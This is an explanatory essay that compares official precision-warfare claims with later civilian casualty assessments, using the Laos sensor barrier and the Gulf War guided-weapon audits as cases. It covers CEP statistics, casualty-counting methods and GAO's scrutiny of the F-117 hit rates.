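# Precision warfare claims and later civilian casualty assessments, from the Vietnam War to AI targeting

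## What precision means and how civilian deaths are counted

President Barack Obama called the American air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria "the most precise air campaign in history". *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, drew on the military's own files and visits to more than 100 casualty sites. It found that far more civilians had died than the 1,417 the military acknowledged.

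Precision warfare is the use of sensors and guided weapons to find a chosen target and destroy it with little other damage. Its main tool is the precision-guided munition, a bomb or missile that steers itself or is steered by an operator to its aim point after release. During the Vietnam War, laser-guided bombs first let a single aircraft destroy a target in one attack. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) puts the share of American attacks that used precision munitions at 8.8 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 per cent in the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Guidance also became cheap. A tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one cost about $22,000.

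Officials and manufacturers have promised that each new generation of equipment would spare civilians. Since 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven to analyse drone video with artificial intelligence, similar assurances have accompanied software that helps people choose targets. Checking such promises usually means comparing an official count, the civilian deaths that the attacking side acknowledges, with an independent count, which outsiders compile from site visits, local reports, records or surveys.

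### Three claims in one word

People who call a strike precise may mean that the weapon landed where the crew aimed it, that the attacker correctly identified the person, vehicle or building at the aim point (target identification), or that the strike harmed few civilians. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

American aircraft twice bombed warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross during the war in Afghanistan that began in 2001. Markham and Schmitt point out that the missiles landed where the crews had aimed them, but the target was wrongly chosen. The two lawyers therefore use "accuracy" only for hitting the aim point, and "precision" more broadly, to include identifying the target and judging the result. An article in The Conversation, by a writer who has published a book on British drone crews, instead uses "precision" for the size and predictability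 of the blast. The blast matters because a 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit can land within 10 to 30 metres of its target and still kill people several hundred metres away.

An accurate strike on the right target can still kill many people. In June 2015 coalition aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, after planners had calculated that no civilians would die. The explosives inside went off, and a military investigation found that as many as 70 people were killed. Khan, whose findings undermined much of the official account, agrees that American bombs almost always hit their targets, so the dispute is about the other two claims.

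### Hitting the aim point

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Casualties* (2003) gives a CEP of 3,300 feet for a B-17 bomber in the Second World War, 400 feet for Vietnam and 10 feet for the Gulf War.

A formula for the other half follows from work by two statisticians at a US Navy laboratory, Taub and Thomas (1983), in *Confidence Intervals for CEP When the Errors Are Elliptical Normal*. Suppose that errors along and across the line of flight are independent, centre on the aim point and follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that a weapon lands within a distance r is then 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²). Setting that chance to one half gives CEP = 1.1774σ, and substituting for σ gives:

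Share landing within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 metres, half the weapons land within 10 metres of the target, about 94 per cent within 20 metres and 99.8 per cent within 30. The same formula explains why Second World War bombing took so many bombs. With a CEP of 3,300 feet, about one bomb in 4,400 hits a target 60 feet in radius. Markham and Schmitt report that a high probability of destroying a point target took some 9,000 bombs, which would produce about two hits on average. With the Vietnam War's CEP of 400 feet, about one bomb in 65 would have hit the same target.

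A quoted CEP can mislead. In an example from Taub and Thomas, ten test shots give an estimate of 116 feet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 88 to 167 feet. They warn that the simple formula can mislead badly when errors are larger in one direction than the other. *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* defines CEP using a circle centred on either the target or the average point of impact. If the average point of impact is used, bombs that all fall close together a hundred metres from the target have an excellent CEP. The formula also makes very large misses look rarer than they are, because errors from guidance failures or mistyped coordinates don't follow a bell curve.

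### Where civilian deaths come from

Weapons missing their targets are only one of several causes of civilian harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) identify two main causes, drawing on their research organisation CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents, most of them from American operations. The first is misidentification, in which troops misread the behaviour or appearance of civilians, or link information about a real enemy to the wrong car or house. The second is collateral damage around a genuine target, which can happen because planners do not see people indoors, people enter the area late, a weapon misses, its blast reaches further than planned, or something at the target explodes.

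In about half the cases in which civilians died in Afghanistan, the civilians were themselves the target. Commanders had assumed that they died because they were near valid targets. CNA (2018) describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Better-guided bombs do not prevent deaths caused by this kind of mistake.

In an invented example, an attacker carries out 1,000 strikes with a CEP of 10 metres, and any weapon that lands more than 20 metres from its aim point counts as a miss. By the formula, about 62 weapons miss. Ten of these misses kill civilians, at an average of 2.5 deaths each. Another 50 strikes kill three civilians each because the attacker mistook them for fighters, and 40 strikes on correct targets kill an average of 2.5 bystanders each. Half of the 100 harmful strikes are misidentifications, as in Afghanistan.

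| Cause | Strikes that kill civilians | Deaths | Deaths with CEP halved | Deaths with misidentifications halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong identifications | 50 | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Bystanders at correct targets | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 275 | 250 | 200 |

Halving the circular error probable (CEP) to 5 metres would nearly eliminate misses, since only one weapon in 65,000 would land more than 20 metres from its aim point. This would prevent at most 25 of the 275 deaths, or 9 per cent, and halving the CEP again would prevent no more. Halving the number of wrong identifications would prevent 75.

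The real proportions are uncertain. Pentagon files on Iraq and Syria listed misidentification in only 4 per cent of the cases the military accepted. At the sites Khan's team visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries, while failure to detect civilians figured in nearly three-quarters. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because causes overlap. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) explains that in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the military both mistook an aid worker for a militant and failed to see children outside the video frame. If unseen bystanders are the larger problem, the 150 and the 100 in the table swap, and the gain from a smaller CEP stays about the same.

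Guidance is still useful. With a CEP of 100 metres, 97 per cent of weapons would land more than 20 metres off, and misses would far outweigh every other factor. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. But Lewis told Khan that the military uses the improvement to make attacks it could not have made before, such as in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. Total deaths can then rise even as deaths per strike fall.

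### Judging a strike afterwards

Battle damage assessment is the attacker's own judgement, and usually the first, of what a strike hit and destroyed. Much of the evidence is overhead video, which shows a collapsed roof better than the people under it, so the attacker tends to judge strikes successful. In April 2016 the US military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State, in a strike on a house in Mosul. The strike killed four civilians but not Prakash, whom Turkey arrested months later.

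Claims that civilians died go through a separate test. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets the current American procedure. A cell gathers reports from military units, aid groups, the press and the public, and checks them for a date, a time and a specific location. Reviewers then search operational records for a strike that fits, and may recommend closing the case if they find none. If they find one, assessors judge whether it "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Nobody directly involved in the strike may assess it, and assessors can accept a claim without imagery.

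That is a low standard on paper, but in practice an allegation must pass several checks, and a missing record counts against it at each one. Khan obtained 1,311 assessments made from 2014 to 2018 under an earlier version of the system, and the military had accepted the allegation in 216 of them. It dismissed more than half of the rest because its logs showed no matching strike or too many possible ones, and Khan found numerous errors and gaps in those logs. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The newer rules encourage a wider search, but access is still a problem. For the three Yemen strikes of 2025 in which the Pentagon accepted civilian deaths, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* records no site visits or witness interviews by the units involved, because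 the territory was contested. A false or planted allegation could make an official count too high, but errors usually make it too low.

Investigators who visit a strike site find people whom the cameras missed. Khan's team toured wreckage and checked death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. The work is slow and often incomplete. Of 60 sites where the military had already accepted civilian deaths, the team could find the exact impact point and surviving witnesses at only 35. Sewall notes in *Chasing Success* (2016) that Human Rights Watch analyses only the cases it can fully document. Totals from site visits therefore tend to be too low, although the figure for one house may be too high if relatives describe a fighter as a civilian. Official data have sometimes been even less complete. When US Air Force analysts set out in 2009 to answer criticism over Afghanistan, they found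 that the military had not systematically recorded civilian deaths, and they asked Human Rights Watch for its data.

Monitoring local media covers far more strikes. Groups such as Airwars, a British organisation, collect news and social-media reports of each one. Double counting and propaganda inflate the totals, while missing reports from remote places lower them, so whether a total is too high or too low depends on the war and on how strictly the compiler screens reports. Early estimates for Afghanistan differed widely. By January 2002 the economist Marc Herold, reading the international press online, had counted 4,050 civilians killed by American bombs. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank, estimated 1,000 to 1,300 for the same period.

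A named list records each victim individually, with an age or identity number where possible. Names make duplicates easy to remove and let outsiders check entries. The list usually undercounts deaths because it leaves out unidentified bodies and families with no survivor to report them. It may also mix fighters with civilians.

Researchers conducting household surveys ask a random sample of households who has died and scale up the answer, so they do not need to find every death. If 2,000 households sampled from a million report ten deaths in total, the estimate is 5,000, and each extra death in the sample adds 500. Margins of error are therefore wide, and a sample that happens to include one badly bombed street can produce an estimate that is far too high. Households in which everyone died cannot answer, which lowers the estimate. Respondents often cannot say whose bomb caused a death.

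Researchers can estimate the deaths that no list contains by matching names across overlapping lists. Suppose one list has 200 names, another has 150, and 100 names appear on both, so together they cover 250 people. If the lists are independent, the second includes half the names on the first, so it presumably includes half of all deaths. The total is then about 300, with about 50 deaths on neither list. The estimate comes out too low when the lists draw on the same hospitals, which increases the overlap, and too high when they cover different districts or spell names differently, which reduces the number of matches.

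Anyone counting civilian deaths also has to decide who was a civilian. Under the law of armed conflict, a person whose status is in doubt is considered a civilian, yet Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international relations, observes that both American and outside counts often leave such people out. Lewis and Holewinski, quoted on the blog emptywheel, describe Afghan strikes in which the military believed everyone it hit was a combatant until a later investigation found that many or all were civilians. They add that independent investigators can also be wrong.

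### What a count can prove

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and to target only fighters, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the specific military gain the attacker foresees. Under both rules, an attack's legality depends on what the attacker knew and expected beforehand, so a lawful strike may kill civilians, even if the attacker knew it would. Commanders can set tighter limits through rules of engagement, which are orders on when troops may use force and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. The Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs on Hawija, flew only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero.

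Whether a casualty count contradicts an official's claim depends on what the official claimed. One civilian death is enough to disprove a statement that a strike killed only fighters, but even a large death toll does not by itself disprove an assurance that every strike was lawful. Testing a claim that a campaign was the most precise in history requires comparing rates, such as the civilian harm rate that Lewis and Ilachinski use, which is the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by the total number of strikes. They caution that this rate also varies with the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the kind of operation.

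Forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between how confident a source says it is and how often it is right. An intelligence officer who is 95 per cent sure of each of 200 targets should be wrong about ten of them. If 50 turn out to be wrong, the officer is overconfident. American rules in Iraq and Syria called for "reasonable certainty" about a target, which is hard to score because it has no number. A forecast of zero civilian deaths is easier to score. Had planners forecast zero for all 1,000 strikes in the worked example, they would have been right 900 times. They would have been well calibrated if they had claimed to be 90 per cent sure, but overconfident if they had claimed near certainty. One bad outcome, even one as bad as Hawija, cannot show whether forecasts are well calibrated.

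The undercount factor is the independent count divided by the official count for the same strikes and period. American strikes on Yemen in 2025 give a small example. The Pentagon accepted 153 civilian deaths. The Yemeni group Mwatana, in Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), counted 208 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a factor of 1.4. Airwars had at least 224, as Middle East Eye reported, which makes it 1.5. (Where Khan's team checked accepted cases that no outside investigator had already documented on the ground, the true toll was nearly double the official one.)

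The factor is only as reliable as the independent count in its numerator, and it can change as cases close, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when it reported the 153 deaths. The factor also doesn't show which strikes account for the gap. For the strike on Ras Isa port, the deadliest of the campaign, the Pentagon's count of 80 deaths and Airwars' count of 84 nearly agree, so most of the difference must come from strikes in which the Pentagon has accepted no deaths. Mwatana's study attributes five more deaths to earlier American strikes on Yemen, and the Pentagon has acknowledged none from its 2024 attacks there. When the official count is zero, the factor is undefined, and the two counts have to be reported separately.

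## 1943 to 1973: the Norden bombsight and the sensor barrier in Laos

The Norden bombsight was a mechanical computer that American bomber crews used in the Second World War to work out, from height, speed and wind, when to release their bombs. Theodore Barth, president of the company that made it, said that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. Crews on practice ranges were less accurate, but in clear weather and from about half that height they put half their bombs within a few hundred feet of the aim point. Even with a circular error probable (CEP) of 400 feet, meaning that half the bombs land within 400 feet of the aim point, nearly 99 per cent would land within 1,000 feet.

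The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry begun before the war ended, found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point, a CEP of roughly 1,760 feet. The 3,300 feet usually given for the B-17 would put only 6 per cent within 1,000 feet, so that figure probably describes a worse period of the war. Cloud, smoke, German guns and releasing bombs in formation had no equivalent on the range. Accuracy improved, and the monthly share within 1,000 feet peaked at 70 per cent in February 1945.

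Guided bombs later reduced these errors, but crews still had to know where to aim. This was difficult on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through the forests of southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its war in the South.

### A barrier supported from the air

In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a line of mines and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. Senior commanders opposed it. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who had lost faith in the bombing, took the idea that summer to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the government. They told him that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war, and they proposed a barrier of sensors and small mines that aircraft would drop and monitor.

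The scientists estimated the barrier's cost at perhaps $800 million, excluding aircraft, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign. Their report also warned that the barrier would need constant improvement because the enemy could trick the sensors, sweep the mines, bring up anti-aircraft guns or find new routes.

North Vietnamese artillery soon stopped work on the ground section, just south of the border between North and South Vietnam. The section in Laos, which became known by the code name Igloo White, began operating in December 1967. After the United States stopped bombing the North in November 1968, Igloo White became the basis of Commando Hunt, a series of seven air campaigns that targeted the trail until the spring of 1972.

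### From sensor to strike

Aircraft first dropped sensors beside known roads in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. Acoustic sensors, which engineers had adapted from submarine-hunting buoys, hung by parachute in the trees and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors drove into the soil and registered vibration. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so crews had to drop replacements. *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), an Air Force study of the first months, also describes tiny explosives that made a noise underfoot for the acoustic sensors to pick up, and mines that could injure people and damage truck tyres.

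The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach the ground station, so an aircraft circled the area day and night to relay them. Task Force Alpha, a unit of about 400 people at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand, fed the signals into two of the most powerful IBM computers then available, which held maps of the trail and the position of each sensor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the analysts' main trouble was telling trucks from false alarms caused by wind, thunder, earth tremors and animals, "especially frogs".

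The order in which sensors went off gave a convoy's direction, and the time between signals gave its speed. For example, trucks that passed one string at 9.00 p.m. and another, four kilometres further on, at 9.16 were moving at 15 kilometres an hour. At that speed they would reach a bend five kilometres beyond the second string at 9.36. If the drivers slowed to 12 kilometres an hour after the second string, they would still be a kilometre short of the bend when bombs timed for 9.36 fell. Later signals could correct the estimate, but only where the Air Force had planted more sensors.

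Analysts radioed the target to an airborne command post, a converted transport aircraft. Normally a forward air controller then flew to the location, confirmed the target by eye and guided in the attack. In a later technique called Commando Bolt, jets flew at night and bombed the position that the sensors indicated. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in February 1971 that the Air Force was not aiming at a precise point, because "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets". Aircraft therefore used weapons that covered an area.

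By then, laser-guided bombs that could hit a single truck were also in use over the trail. Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, the command that ran the air war, thought they almost guaranteed a hit. But someone still had to find the truck and hold a laser beam on it, at night and through foliage.

### The promises and the totals

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam and now headed the Army, predicted in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* that enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" by data links, computers and automated fire control. He expected the chance of killing with the first round to approach certainty, and "no more than 10 years" to separate the Army from this "automated battlefield". He conceded that some would find the forecast unrealistic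 while infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting. His evidence was the recent experience of finding the enemy in Vietnam.

The Air Force was as confident about Laos. "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine," one officer told a journalist in 1971, adding that the enemy once had darkness and trees to hide in and now had nothing. The Seventh Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 dry season, when the roads were passable, then 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Nalty gives slightly more than 19,000 for 1970–71 and 46,000 for the four seasons through 1971–72, which leaves roughly 10,000 for the last. The totals include trucks that gunships found with their own equipment, and the published figures do not show how many were found using the sensors.

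McNamara had expected the whole barrier to cost about $1 billion. In *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, put spending on sensors and their munitions at $1.6 billion up to mid-1971. Nalty puts the cost at over $2 billion, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, plus about $200 million a year in running costs.

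### How a truck became a kill

The truck totals were based mainly on what aircrews saw. At night over forest, the evidence was often a fire or a secondary explosion, in which fuel or ammunition on the ground explodes after the bomb. GAO noted that positive confirmation required someone to assess the damage almost immediately, but frequently the weather was too bad, there were no troops to send, or the area was too dangerous.

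Several kinds of error could inflate such a count. A fire might come from stores beside the road, or two crews might report the same burning truck. Repairs inflated it further. If mechanics got a truck running again after each of two strikes and a third strike burned it out, the total of trucks "destroyed or damaged" rose by three, though North Vietnam had lost only one truck.

Crews also underreported damage, because they could not see much of what they hit. Project CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force history put online decades later, covers the results of Lam Son 719, the South Vietnamese invasion of southern Laos in February and March 1971, which American aircraft supported. It calls the accuracy of the crews' damage figures "open to question" but judges them incomplete and conservative, since trees and weather hid many results. It is much more critical of South Vietnam's claim to have destroyed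 170,000 tons of ammunition in the operation. North Vietnam had sent only 160,000 tons of supplies of all kinds into Laos during three Commando Hunt campaigns.

The Air Force cut its own truck total for 1970–71 by 1,500 under new scoring criteria. Slay came to doubt that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with Commando Bolt.

### Checking the truck count

Trucks can be checked in the same way as the ammunition. North Vietnam got its trucks from abroad, so its losses had to fit with its imports and with the size of its fleet. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) set out the figures. Intelligence analysts in Washington had long thought that pilots overestimated, and they counted only 75 per cent of the trucks reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged. For 1971 the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 destroyed and 7,000 damaged, which this formula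 reduced to about 15,200. (Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the formula as a discount of 75 per cent, but in 1971 it removed only about 40 per cent.)

Even the reduced figures, which came to nearly 48,000 trucks for 1965 to 1971, were too high to match North Vietnam's imports and fleet size. The country imported an estimated 36,400 trucks over those years, while its fleet roughly doubled, from between 10,000 and 12,000 early in the war to between 18,000 and 23,000. These numbers imply that it lost about 23,000 to 30,000 trucks to bombing and every other cause.

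| Trucks lost in North Vietnam and Laos, 1965 to 1971 | Number |
|---|---|
| Air Force reports, destroyed and damaged | about 81,100 |
| Air Force reports, destroyed only | about 54,300 |
| After the intelligence agencies' discount | nearly 48,000 |
| Implied by imports and fleet size | about 23,000 to 30,000 |

On these figures, the Air Force counted about twice as many destroyed trucks as was possible. The import estimate is the weak point, because the CIA had limited data on deliveries from China and expected its figure for 1971 to rise. But the Air Force's count could be right only if North Vietnam had imported at least 60,000 trucks and the CIA had missed some 24,000 of them. The CIA may well have undercounted imports moderately, but an undercount that large is hard to believe.

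Air & Space Forces Magazine cites Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian who defended the claims because the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number that the Air Force claimed in Laos. Mark concluded that the claims were a reasonable basis for discussion, though the match did not prove them. But a growing fleet must import more trucks than it loses, so a match between imports and claims suggests that the claims were too high. Nalty adds that North Vietnam may have placed its large truck orders of 1971 to prepare for its invasion of the South in March 1972, since most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks beforehand.

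Officials had doubted the figures for years. An undated CIA memorandum agreed that one November's strikes in Laos had been especially effective, but still allowed for "the inflation known to exist in pilot reporting". It also disputed the American ambassador's claim that practically no trucks were reaching Route 9, the main road across the trail. Aerial reconnaissance had shown that at least 15 per cent of the trucks sighted in the region were on that road or south of it.

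Congress began asking questions in 1970. Senator William Proxmire wanted to know what the sensors had achieved, whether they would draw the United States into more guerrilla wars and whether police might use them on Americans. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971) covers three days of closed hearings that a special subcommittee held that November. In April 1971 the staff of another Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, did not take the truck figures seriously and generally discounted them by about 30 per cent. The latest annual total was well above the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had.

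GAO, which had looked into the programme at Proxmire's request, could not settle the matter. It thought that the sensors had probably saved American lives and destroyed enemy vehicles, but combat reports gave no complete picture of how many. An objective evaluation, it concluded, was "not feasible", and so buying more sensors was a question of policy for the executive branch and Congress. (Its audit of the guided weapons of the 1991 Gulf War, some 25 years later, had better records to work with.)

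### What the sensors did achieve

The kill totals were much less reliable than the detection. For *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia* (1974), a contractor's study for the Pentagon's research agency, Johnson, Joyce and colleagues interviewed people who had used wartime intelligence. Those who had fought on the ground mostly called it inadequate, while those who had worked on the bombing of the trail were much more satisfied. The system sometimes found more moving vehicles than aircraft could attack. Project CHECO estimates that during the dry season of 1969–70, Task Force Alpha passed on to the airborne command post only 4 per cent of the truck movements it processed, because the full number would have swamped the controllers.

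The strongest evidence for the sensors comes from Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the Laotian border that North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. Task Force Alpha diverted sensors there before it had finished testing them against soldiers on foot. The sensors revealed patterns of movement around the base and provided targets for artillery and aircraft. Even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier project, said that the sensors worked. Conditions were favorable because large numbers of enemy troops were close to the base and guns were ready to fire.

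The trail was harder to monitor because sensors could cover only roads that the Air Force already knew about, and North Vietnam was building one or two miles of new road a day. Its soldiers destroyed the sensors they found, drove animals past others and, Nalty suggests, may have played recordings of truck noise. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after coming down the trail undetected.

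People who served in the campaign disagreed about its effect on supplies. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. Colonel Herman Gilster, an operations analyst, calculated that the cargo getting through fell sharply after the 1969–70 season, and suggested that North Vietnam might have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were running down. But he also pointed out that Hanoi could fight when it had supplies and wait when it did not, so even a real cut might not have hurt it much. Nalty concludes that Commando Hunt did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

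### Civilians under the barrier

Almost nobody counted the civilians these strikes killed. The Air Force's table of damage from Lam Son 719 has lines for guns, trucks, boats, tanks, stores, road cuts and enemy dead, but none for civilians.

People lived in the region. Nalty describes hill communities who hunted and burned clearings to plant crops, and Laotians who worked as labourers on the trail. Tchepone, a main way station for North Vietnamese supplies, was also a village. The civilian status of Laotians who repaired roads for the North Vietnamese army is debatable, as is that of similar workers in many later wars, but farmers on the way to their fields were clearly civilians.

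The sensors could not tell the difference. They registered sound and vibration, and GAO reported that they were suited mainly to places where any movement "is considered evidence of unfriendly activity". The system therefore left target identification to an assumption about the area. Gatlin quotes an unnamed American source who told a Bangkok newspaper that the sensors were in places with no friendly troops, so that they would not call in raids on Laotian soldiers. That answer left out villagers. (The programme's engineers had met the same problem in one of their odder schemes, which was to train pigeons to land on trucks with explosives. The pigeons could not tell a communist truck from any other.)

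There were some safeguards. The American ambassador in Laos had to approve each area before aircraft planted sensors there, and a forward air controller who went to look at a target might see that it was a cart or a family on foot. Commando Bolt aircraft struck in the dark without this visual check. The mines also injured whoever stepped on them, and one type of cluster bomb scattered bomblets that could explode up to half an hour after they were armed.

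The limits of the sensors became a practical concern only in 1972, when planners considered using them to police a cease-fire, under which ordinary traffic might return to the roads. General Lucius Clay Jr., who commanded the Air Force in the Pacific, doubted that the system could "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic", and it had been no better at this during the bombing.

The closest thing to a later casualty count is a Lao government survey published more than thirty years after the war. It recorded about 50,000 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded munitions since 1964, about 20,000 of them after the fighting ended. Savannakhet, a province that the trail crossed, had the most casualties. The survey was not designed to count people who died in the air strikes themselves.

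No official or independent count of civilian deaths exists for the barrier, so an undercount factor cannot be calculated. The strikes it guided may have killed few civilians, because the area was remote and the strikes replaced bombing near North Vietnamese cities, or they may have killed many whom crews recorded as enemy troops or never saw. The CIA could test the truck claims because it had estimates of imports and photographs of truck parks. Nobody had comparable records of who lived along the trail, and North Vietnamese troops controlled the area investigators would have needed to visit.

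## 1991: guided bombs, the Patriot missile and the Gulf War audits

In January 1991 the United States and its allies went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The war lasted 43 days, and the main ground campaign took up only the last 100 hours. At televised briefings, officers showed film from attacking aircraft of laser-guided bombs flying down ventilator shafts. Guided weapons made up about 8 per cent of the munitions by weight and roughly one in 20 by number, though they accounted for 84 per cent of the cost. Viewers could easily have concluded from the film that the whole air war looked like this.

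### The claims

The F-117 stealth aircraft got much of the credit. In its official report on the war, sent to Congress in April 1992, the Pentagon said that 1,634 of the F-117's 2,040 bombs, or 80 per cent, had hit their targets. Lockheed, which built the aircraft, called this "unprecedented". In May 1991 the Secretary of the Air Force said that a target the size of an aircraft shelter could have taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and now took one. Texas Instruments, which made guidance kits for laser-guided bombs, advertised "one target, one bomb".

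The Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships and submarines. The Pentagon reported that 98 per cent launched successfully, and in April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 per cent had hit their targets. The Army used Patriot missiles to try to shoot down Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory in Massachusetts that the missiles had engaged 42 Scuds and intercepted 41.

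Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked GAO to check the claims about aircraft, bombs and cruise missiles. *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) was an unclassified summary of the results. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) supplied most of the figures, after the Pentagon had declassified about 85 per cent of the original report. The auditors interviewed 108 pilots and combined two sets of records. One was a database of strikes on 862 targets from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Air Force's own study of the war. The other was the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime battle damage assessments, which covered only 357 of those targets.

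### Scoring the F-117

The F-117's hit rate came from the wing that flew it, whose analysts watched the aircraft's video after each night's missions and scored the bombs as hits or misses. GAO reviewed the wing's database and found that the evidence for nearly a third of the hits was missing or contradicted the score.

| F-117 hits in the wing's database | Number |
|---|---|
| All reported hits | 1,677 |
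| Database also gives a distance by which the bomb missed | 360 |
| No video | 96 |
| Poor video, or video that did not show the impact | 69 |
| Remarks that contradict the hit, such as "Dud wpn" | 49 |
| Hits with at least one of these problems | 535 |
| Hits that the video supports | 1,142 |

The wing had relaxed its rules for the war. In training, a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aim point counted as a gross error, and a drop without video counted as a miss. In combat, analysts credited any bomb that had probably hurt the enemy, and sometimes they took the pilot's word for it. If a bomb missed its bunker in an ammunition depot and struck the one next door, they counted it as a hit. One of these hits had landed 164.5 metres from its aim point. But the Air Force had told the public that a bomb that struck the right building in the wrong place counted as a miss. Analysts were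 much stricter with other crews, crediting A-10 pilots with only one of every three tanks they claimed.

Excluding all 535 doubtful hits lowers the hit rate to about 55 per cent, GAO's worst case. That is too low, because half of the hits with a recorded miss distance were within five metres of the aim point, where a large bomb would often still have had its intended effect. Excluding only the hits with missing or faulty video or contradictory remarks gives a rate of roughly 70 per cent, which is probably more accurate.

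GAO also looked at planned strikes in which the F-117 dropped no bombs. This happened in 569 of 2,271 planned strikes, usually because of the weather, so a planned strike had a 75 per cent chance of releasing a bomb. Multiplying that by hit rates of 55 and 80 per cent gives a planned strike a 41 to 60 per cent chance of hitting its target. The covering letter to GAO's 1997 report confusingly calls this range the "bomb hit rate". It helps a planner decide how many aircraft to send, but it has little bearing on civilian risk, since people near the target are safer when a pilot who can't see it doesn't drop the bomb.

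The Pentagon conceded that GAO's figure "corrects exaggerated information" in its report to Congress. It added that hitting the target with even two bombs in five was a "quantum leap" in accuracy. This understated the aircraft's accuracy, because two in five was the worst-case share of planned strikes that hit, not of bombs dropped.

Lockheed said that on the war's first night 30 F-117s struck 37 important targets and collapsed Iraq's air defences. The F-117 wing's own database shows hits on only 21 of the 37. Fifteen of the targets belonged to the air defence system, and the F-117s hit nine of them. Intelligence analysts later assessed 11 of the 15 and recommended attacking eight again. Another 167 aircraft also attacked air defence targets that night, and on the third day Air Force intelligence described the system as crippled but still passing information.

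### Bombs and missiles per target

To test the claim of "one target, one bomb", GAO picked 20 targets with a single aim point, such as a bridge or a bunker, that aircraft had attacked with the newest laser-guided bombs. Each target had received at least two bombs. The average was four and the maximum was ten.

This shows how many bombs planners ordered, which may be more than the target needed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker. Aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage, but the planners who ordered further attacks either lacked that information or did not understand it. The Pentagon pointed out that hardened shelters and bridges typically need more than one bomb even after a direct hit, and GAO agreed. The slogan was wrong mainly because one accurate bomb often could not destroy the target, or because nobody could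 tell whether it had.

GAO's best-known figure is that targets assessed as successfully destroyed received on average 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. A "target" could be a whole installation with many aim points. Airfields and similar targets received far more than the average, while surface-to-air missile sites received less than one ton of guided munitions each. The figure shows that the campaign depended on a great weight of unguided bombs, but it cannot be used to measure any weapon's accuracy because GAO did not know the number of aim points per target.

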